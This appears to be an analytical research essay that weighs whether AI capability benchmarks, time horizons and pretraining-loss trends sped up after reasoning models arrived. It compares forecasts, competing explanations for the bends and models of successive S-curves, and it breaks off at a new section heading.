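The pace in 2025 was 56 per cent faster than the historical average and 37 per cent faster than in 2024. The last row adds little evidence of further acceleration, because its four-month figure is rounded and the article does not limit it to 2026.

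Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 underestimated the faster pace. In January 2026, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run rate since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At the long-run rate, that gain would have taken about eight months, but Anthropic released the two models two and a half months apart.

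The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and for many of them it had estimated the time without anyone completing the task. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, so the suite had few tasks hard enough to measure a better model. Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless raised the forecast for the end of 2026 to over 100 hours.

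Adding longer tasks may not fully solve this. Cotra points out that a month-long software project is easier for a team to divide into parts than a one-hour debugging job. If a model can already do each part, a project of several months may be little harder for it than one of several weeks. Time horizons could then rise sharply without an equally large gain in ability.

METR was still updating its plot in November 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

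### What would the old lines have predicted for November 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored a record 174 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The table compares that score with four straight lines fitted to Epoch AI's September data. Epoch AI fitted the second and fourth lines. The first and third use the same scores but fewer models.

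| Models used for the line | Points a year | Forecast for 9 November 2026 | Actual score minus forecast | Years ahead, at the line's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters before o1 (5 models) | 2.3 | 134 | 40 | 17 |
| All non-reasoning record-setters (10) | 6.4 | 146 | 28 | 4.3 |
| Non-reasoning record-setters since Claude 3 Opus (9) | 10.8 | 156 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Reasoning record-setters to June 2026 (13) | 14.2 | 168 | 6 | 0.4 |

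All three non-reasoning lines are far too low. Epoch AI's non-reasoning line ends in February 2025, when the top of its 90 per cent range was about five points above the line. The range would have to widen almost sixfold to include Fable 5.2's score. The old trend survived in the loose sense but failed in the strict one, since progress was faster than it predicted, as with ImageNet after AlexNet.

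The first row is the fairest test of naive extrapolation, since Epoch AI's non-reasoning line includes five models released after o1. It is also the least reliable, because it has only five points and its slope depends heavily on GPT-4's March 2023 score, which could be anywhere from 121 to 130. Starting earlier would make the line steeper. In an older version of the index, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and the best score then rose by about 5 points a year until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even at that rate, the forecast for November 2026 would have been only about 142.

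The reasoning line did much better. Its 90 per cent range for 9 November was 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge of that range, about five months ahead of the line. The newest model in the fit had come out five months earlier, so this was a real forecast, though a short one.

However, the forecast and the score come from different versions of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's later analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166, while the November newsletter gives it 169. If re-estimation had raised all the top models by three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the earlier version, well within the forecast range. It would still have been about 25 points above the non-reasoning line, so that line would still have greatly underestimated its score.

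### Progress may have sped up before o1

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using scores up to December 2025, fitted a change of slope to the ECI trend without labelling models as reasoning or non-reasoning. It estimated that progress became 90 per cent faster from April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. For METR's time horizon, it found a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024.

The April date could be a side effect of the fitting method. A common way to fit a bend is to require the two straight segments to meet, as Epoch AI did for the piecewise line in its later study. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the second segment would have to start before September to reach the higher scores. Extending Epoch AI's two separate ECI lines supports this explanation. They cross in February 2024, so a fit that allows no jump would tend to put the bend between February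 and September.

The other possibility is that non-reasoning models had already started to improve faster. Their best score rose 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11.1 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. The rate of 6.4 points a year therefore averages an almost flat year and a fast one. If we take only the fast year as the old trend, the jump at o1 is still about five points, but the slope after it is 1.3 times as steep as the old one rather than 2.2 times.

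That flat first year is uncertain. Epoch AI scores the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 121.9, more than four points below the March version. If the March score is too high, progress before o1 was steadier and faster than it looks, and the later change of slope was smaller.

Even if non-reasoning models did start to improve faster in 2024, the new training may have been partly responsible. Epoch AI's division between reasoning and non-reasoning models reflects three developments: more computation at answer time, more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models that write out their reasoning. Epoch AI labels models by how they answer, so a model it counts as non-reasoning could still have been trained with more reinforcement learning. The change in training may therefore have begun before the first models labeled as reasoning appeared.

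Whichever date is right, a trend line fitted to the older models gives a poor forecast for 2026. But the longer before o1 the acceleration began, the more likely it is that better pretraining or larger budgets contributed to it, along with reasoning models.

### Mathematics and code

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

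METR's latest tests show a similar gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to apply reinforcement learning where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

These results show how good the models were in late 2026, but not how fast they had been improving. Models can be poor at a task and still be improving at it much faster than before. To find out whether judgement also began improving faster in 2024, researchers would need scores for older models on the same tasks. Epoch AI says it would like to add measures outside mathematics and programming, but few benchmarks cover a long enough range of models.

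A single overall score can also hide differences between fields. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index and 164 on the software engineering version. If the two scales are comparable, the difference equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model, scored lower than Astra overall but higher in software engineering, at 167.

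High scores do not guarantee good results at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is large inside AI companies too. For tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time, the length estimated from ECI scores and METR's data was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

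Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and staff may hand models different kinds of work from those METR tests, so some gap is to be expected. A constant gap would leave the trend unchanged, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not affect the doubling time. However, Naam also found that from June to October 2026 the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the METR-based estimates did. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference lasts, the benchmarks will overstate how fast models are improving at real work.

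### Errors the measures might share

The three measures that show the same acceleration overlap, so they are not three separate confirmations of it. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath and mock olympiad problems that also count towards the ECI, and many of the same models set the records on all three. An unusual choice of problems or an unusually strong model could affect more than one measure. The acceleration could also be due to chance, since Ho and colleagues' method often detected accelerations in simulated data that had none.

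METR's formula for the time horizon assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the results for 228 tasks and 26 models. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rose with length. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, but would need a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

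This easy stretch probably made the acceleration look smaller than it was, although such a stretch could also make progress seem to speed up when it had not. Working back from Opus 4.5's five hours at the doubling times for 2024 and 2025, the best models reached 30 minutes in the second half of 2024. They were therefore on the easy stretch mainly before the break, which would have made the earlier progress look too fast. After that, each doubling required more improvement, yet doublings came more quickly. Fithian's correction might explain why horizons grew faster in 2024 than the historical average, but it makes the acceleration in 2025 harder to dismiss.

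Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. METR treats each task's time as exact, even when only a few people completed the task or nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, much less than the change from 210 days to 135.

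ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR also biased its results by giving its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical expert. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter still.

Gaps in coverage add some uncertainty about timing. METR skips some releases and measures others late, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some that were no longer available, and early ones such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 that would have needed different software. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but the updated series has little data from before 2023 for estimating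 the older trend.

The ECI may also be biased towards straight lines. The forum user dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models with existing benchmarks in mind. If each new benchmark is harder than the last by a similar amount, the index could rise steadily even when ability does not. This would tend to hide a change of slope, so it is a better reason to doubt that the line has been steady since 2024 than to doubt the break.

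### Steady or still accelerating?

Epoch AI describes the reasoning trend as a straight line, but its data could also fit a second acceleration. The best score rose by 7.6 points (9.5 a year) in the ten months from o1 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by 12.2 points (18.2 a year) in the eight months to Claude Fable 5. Starting with o1-mini instead of o1 raises the first rate to 12.8 points a year, so the size of any acceleration depends heavily on the starting point.

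METR found a larger change at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that model abilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI systems helping with research. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

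The public evidence again raises the question of whether the trend jumped or changed slope. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a series of larger models, in 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that scores for public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a new slope, and found a rate 1.63 times the earlier one. On that reading, progress sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate, because the jump accounts for part of the gain.

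In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from using AI in its own research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Google DeepMind's steady index is compatible with the 2024 break, because the company was reporting on whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, a later change than the arrival of reasoning models. The steady index is evidence against a second acceleration across the industry. Anthropic may have sped up while Google DeepMind did not, or the two companies' indexes may measure different things.

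### A one-time catch-up?

The faster trend might also be temporary. Companies at first used very little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. They cannot keep doing this once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

Suppose a company uses 1 per cent of its training computation for reinforcement learning. Each year, it triples its total training computation and multiplies the reinforcement-learning part by ten. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 3.3 per cent after one year, 11 per cent after two and 37 per cent after three. A fourth tenfold increase would require 123 per cent of the total. From then on, computation for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total, and the extra progress it brought may fade.

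These numbers are invented, but dprkay suspects that companies are already near this limit. The share of training computation that goes to reinforcement learning seems so high that it may be impossible to double again. Growth from higher spending may also be running out. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's data, the company's heaviest AI users among its researchers doubled their spending on AI in about five weeks in mid-2026, to $7,500 a day, which leaves room for only a few more doublings.

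Progress may be less closely tied to reinforcement learning than the example implies. ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Companies increased it greatly, but progress was only about 50 per cent faster than before, with no very large jumps. Because the rapid increase added less than expected, progress may also slow less when that increase ends.

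In a passage about its work at Anthropic, quoted by dprkay, METR is confident that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. This is evidence against attributing the gains since late 2025 simply to more spending. It does not establish how much of the change in 2024 came from moving computation into reinforcement learning, which can happen without changing the total.

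If the catch-up hypothesis is right, the change in slope is a one-time jump in scores spread over several years. Scores would stay well above the old line, but the rate of improvement would fall back towards 6 points a year. There was no sign of this slowdown by November 2026, when Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster line.

A slowdown might take time to show. If the best score rose by only 6.4 points a year after Fable 5.2, it would reach about 180 in November 2027, while the reasoning line gives 182. That difference is smaller than the line's margin of error, so scores would still seem to follow the line. A year later, the figures would be 187 and 196.

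## Did the older pretraining trend continue underneath?

Developers can measure how good a reasoning model is at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. These measurements give a second trend line for the same models, and we can check whether its slope changed when reasoning models arrived.

### What pretraining loss measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text the model has not seen, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities:

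loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.92. At 50 per cent the loss would be 0.69, and at 100 per cent it would be zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

Later training does not affect the loss, because testers measure it on the base model, the version that exists before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Letting a model write out its reasoning does not lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

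Loss is an imperfect guide to ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be very capable. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic warns of a more realistic problem, which is that developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format.

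### From recurrent networks to transformers

The loss trend had already been through one change of method. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, directly compares the words in a passage with one another. It can process them all at once during training, which suits GPUs.

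*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach a given loss, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimated that the computation needed halved every eight to nine months on average, and that the transformer gave the same improvement as a 3- to 46-fold increase in computation. At that halving time, ordinary algorithmic progress would have taken between 1.1 and 3.9 years to produce the same gain.

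"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" attributes just over a tenth of the decade's algorithmic gains to the transformer, and finds that larger models and datasets had recently contributed more to performance than better algorithms. Its halving time for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is an average over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether a line fitted before 2017 would have predicted the years after it.

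Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's advantage depends heavily on the size of the model. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of training in 2023, they estimate that switching from an LSTM to a transformer was equivalent to a 352-fold increase in computation, or about six years of progress at the earlier study's rate. They extrapolated the 352-fold figure from measured scaling trends because nobody trains LSTMs that large. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress they considered might be equivalent to only a 20-fold increase.

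By this estimate, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a later finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came in rare large steps separated by long periods of small refinements, and was less smooth than an average halving time implies.

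A method whose advantage grows with scale may barely show on a trend line at first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. It might save 10 per cent of compute at 10²⁰ operations but a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A forecaster who saw only the small test would expect a tiny jump. As developers trained larger models each year, the advantage would keep growing, and the trend would start to steepen well after the invention.

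### OpenAI's record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reports OpenAI's loss figures for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should use the loss figures to compare models and set shared safety limits.

Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which means that the typical probability the model assigned to the right token rose from 37 to 40 per cent. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a loss of about 0.904. Loss had therefore almost stopped falling before the first reasoning models came out that September, and it stayed nearly flat afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years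 later.

The loss then dropped. Mowshowitz says the improvement began with GPT-5.3 and calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47 per cent.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest model, which was still internal. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how analysts fit the trend.

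By November 2026, nine months after the bend, the new line was about 0.10 below the old one, equal to 4.6 years of progress at the old rate. Using the range of four to ten gives a lead of 2.3 to 6.8 years. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending METR's earlier line would have been far too pessimistic.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

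### How solid is the bend?

The earlier slope may be wrong because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change.

If the old tokenizer split a passage into 100 tokens, a loss of 0.91 per token would add up to 91 for the passage. If the new tokenizer splits the same passage into 95 tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 91/95, or 0.958, per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of nearly 6 per cent over GPT-4, compared with less than 1 per cent on the published figures. Correcting for such a change would make the old line steeper and the bend smaller. It would not remove the drop in 2026 unless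 OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the chart could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. A related criticism is that OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so loss could fall faster on this test than on other kinds of text.

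Ivanov tested whether the choice of text mattered by scoring publicly downloadable base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three sets of scores were strongly correlated, and the choice made little difference to the main result. This is reassuring, but it may not hold for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more abruptly than the companies Ivanov tested.

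The loss also fell quickly early on, which a single slope hides. It dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out no more than about a year apart, so it was falling at least half as fast as in 2026. The record could therefore be a fast decline with a long pause in the middle, in which case the pace since February is less unusual than the ratio of seven suggests.

### Anthropic's curve

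Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December 2026 with a curve of Anthropic's losses. It starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability.

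Each company tests on its own code, so only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable, not their values. Techkoll reports that METR also found an acceleration at Anthropic in 2026, though it was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

That comparison makes it unlikely that pretraining in general had stalled between 2023 and 2025, since at least one company kept improving its models with much the same technology. The comparison also means that OpenAI's bend is sharp partly because its models had improved so little in the years before it.

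### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's reply pairs OpenAI's losses with scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage gives the figures for four models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

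GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text. The difference of 0.002 is about one month of progress at METR's earlier rate. But o3's capability score is 22 points higher, a gain that would have taken more than three years at the non-reasoning rate of 6.4 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining still raised ability. But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a worse base model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

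These pairs explain how the best capability score could rise more than twice as fast after September 2024 while the pretraining component hardly moved. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The older pretraining trend continued, but it was nearly flat and contributed little to the rise.

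The split was more even among models with downloadable weights. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best scores among such models. About 52 per cent of the usual pace (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75) would therefore have remained with no improvement in loss. Ivanov cautions that this may not apply to the leading companies' models.

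In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster, but METR sees no matching break in the Epoch index or in an index of its own, according to Techkoll. In a research note dated 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Improving that skill can raise test scores without lowering the loss, and the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models. This is a hypothesis, and METR says such notes get less review than its reports. If it is right, the trend in one component can change sharply without changing the trend in the overall score.

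### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that publicly known facts explain most of the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it applied two years of ordinary research at once and used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's post for leaving it out.

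OpenAI's flat loss is consistent with the company having tried and failed to scale pretraining, as is Anthropic's steadier decline over the same years. But OpenAI could also have postponed bigger pretraining runs that would have worked, because reinforcement learning was producing large gains at the time. Under either explanation, OpenAI's loss would fall quickly once the company returned to pretraining. A recovery at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

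The evidence for accumulated research is a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to gw, he described Spud, a model from about March 2026, which is close to METR's date for the bend, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If the computation needed for a given loss still halved every eight to nine months, two years of research would have the same effect as about a sevenfold increase in computation. Gains of that size released in one model would look like a sudden break even if the researchers had worked at a constant pace.

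Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar case at a much smaller company. It reports a method more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading downloadable base models, achieved through many improvements that compounded over time. Magic matched one of those models, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. This shows that a developer can accumulate large efficiency gains before outsiders see any of them in a model.

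OpenAI also used more computing power. 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* that Brockman said Astra was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. gw argues that the timing fits, and guesses that the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra existed five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

But steady growth in computing power would not bend the line downwards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computation, would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before. To bend the line, the increase in computing power in 2026 would have to be unusually large, or new methods would have to use it better. Davidson's scale-dependent gains are one way that could happen, since larger runs would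 make some of the accumulated research more valuable.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that computing power is not the whole explanation. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. He added that people tend to overestimate how much computation Anthropic's models require.

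Some of the acceleration may come from AI systems that help with research. The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that model abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR credits AI with 80 per cent of the speed-up. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments.

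Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. Attributing that whole doubling to AI would overstate its direct effect.

Other estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by 1.6 times but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is only part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd likewise thought in early 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

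None of these figures is close to seven. AI assistance may have improved by the autumn, and OpenAI may have benefited more than Anthropic did, but even the top of METR's range for Anthropic was a threefold speed-up. Pachocki also expects the largest effect to come later, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027. Lorica notes that AI would contribute to those discoveries.

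nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives another reason to be careful about crediting AI assistance. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The later change could be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. That argument concerns ability scores, so it leaves open what lowered the losses, but it does show that a doubled slope need not mean that AI has begun to speed up research.

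gw's account seems the most plausible for OpenAI, because it explains both the flat years and the date of the bend. AI assistance probably contributed something on top of it. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would separate larger training runs from better methods. Later models will help too, since a company can apply a backlog of research only once. OpenAI's internal November model had a lower loss again, so the backlog, if that is the cause, had not obviously run out by then.

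### A bend without a new method

Every explanation so far involves using the same method better, faster or on a larger scale. Pachocki still describes the core of the process as training a predictor on a very large body of data, which is how OpenAI made GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not published its designs, so it may have changed something fundamental. But nobody outside the company has identified a new method that took over in February 2026, as reinforcement learning did in late 2024 and neural networks did in computer vision in 2012.

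Only one of the two bends in the language-model record came with a change of method that the whole field recognised. That change raised ability scores but barely affected the loss. The loss later bent more sharply than the ability scores had, with no recognised change of method. A milder case occurred in chess engines in 2008, when the largest jump on the SSDF list came from a classical engine and new test computers. A forecaster who had trusted METR's earlier line until a new method appeared would have had no reason to abandon it in early 2026, and would have been years behind by November.

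## Why would a trend stay smooth while the methods beneath it change?

OpenAI's pretraining loss changed course without a new method, but a trend can also stay on course when the method changes. Chess ratings were still close to their old line in the year Stockfish adopted a neural network. In Go, the slower of two lines through the early results gave about the right date for an even match with strong amateurs, although Monte Carlo search had replaced the old programs by then. Five mechanisms could keep a trend steady when methods change, and the ways they fail help explain the jumps and bends in the other histories.

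### One S-curve after another

A new method often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as its easy gains run out. Its scores over time form an S-curve, or sigmoid. A series of S-curves can produce a fairly straight overall trend if each new method takes over as the last one slows.

In an invented example, the first method's score in year t is

100 / (1 + e^(−0.8(t − 2))),

which passes 50 in year 2 and levels off near 100. The second method has twice the ceiling:

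200 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 5))).

Nobody tests the second method before year 3. The table gives the best score each year, then shows what happens if the second curve comes three years earlier or later.

| Year | First method alone | Record, second method on time | Record, three years late | Record, three years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
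| 3 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 124 |
| 4 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 146 |
| 5 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 164 |
| 6 | 96 | 124 | 96 | 176 |
| 7 | 98 | 146 | 98 | 185 |
| 8 | 99 | 164 | 100 | 191 |

If the second method arrives on time, a straight line rising 18.5 points a year passes within six points of every score. If it arrives late, the record gains only 8 points between years 5 and 8. If it arrives early, the record gains 74 points in year 3, which would have taken 4.5 years at the earlier rate, so the record is then 3.5 years ahead of trend.

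Two smooth curves cannot produce a sudden step by themselves. The last column shows one because developers had already improved the second method a great deal before anyone tested it, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo.

A trend made of successive S-curves stays straight only if each new method arrives at the right time and improves at the right rate. Good timing isn't guaranteed. Researchers have more reason to look for alternatives when the old method slows, but the search can take years. Computer Go between 2012 and 2015 resembles the late column, with the handicap stuck at four stones until neural networks arrived. On ImageNet the timing was good, since the older method had stopped improving by 2012, but the trend still bent because the new method improved much faster.

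### Records hide a new method's weak years

A new method does not appear on an aggregate trend until it matches the old one. For example, the neural network won only 11 per cent of its Go games against Pachi, making it about 360 Elo points weaker than a program already far below the record. A chart of record scores leaves out such results, so it never dips when researchers start working on a new method.

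This explains the lack of dips better than it explains a steady slope. A new method can overtake an old one only if it is improving faster at that moment, so a gradual changeover can make the record line steeper but not flatter. If the new method's first public result is already well above the old record, the line jumps.

Taking the maximum across developers can also smooth a change that reaches them at different times. For example, nostalgebraist found that progress accelerated at OpenAI and Anthropic at different times. OpenAI set nearly all the records for a while after its progress sped up, and Anthropic took the lead after its own did. Each company's rate of progress doubled once, but the record's rate did not quadruple.

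Suppose one company improves by 6 points a year and then by 12, while another improves by 7 and later by 14. The record first rises by 6 or 7 points a year, then by 12 while the first company leads, and by 14 after the second passes it. The second company's doubling raises the record's pace by only a sixth, from 12 to 14 points a year.

### Hybrids keep the old method's strength

Developers often replace one part of a system and keep the rest. Stockfish added a neural evaluation to its existing search, AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search, and reasoning models begin as pretrained language models. The new system starts at roughly the old one's level of performance, so it can set a record before the new part is fully developed.

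Much of AlphaGo's strength came from search, which it inherited from older programs. Without search, its improved policy network was about 300 Elo points stronger than Pachi, a 2 dan program. That puts the network a little above 3 dan, when the best older programs were at 6 dan, so it would not have come near the record alone.

A system that replaces only part of the old method can still cause a large jump if that part was limiting the whole system. AlphaGo kept the old search but was 5.3 ranks ahead of its best rival, because rollouts had been a poor way to judge positions. Replacing most of the old method does not always break the trend. Error began to fall much faster after AlexNet discarded hand-designed features, but AlphaZero landed close to the old trend line even though it discarded both the evaluation and the search of classical chess engines.

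### A steady input behind every method

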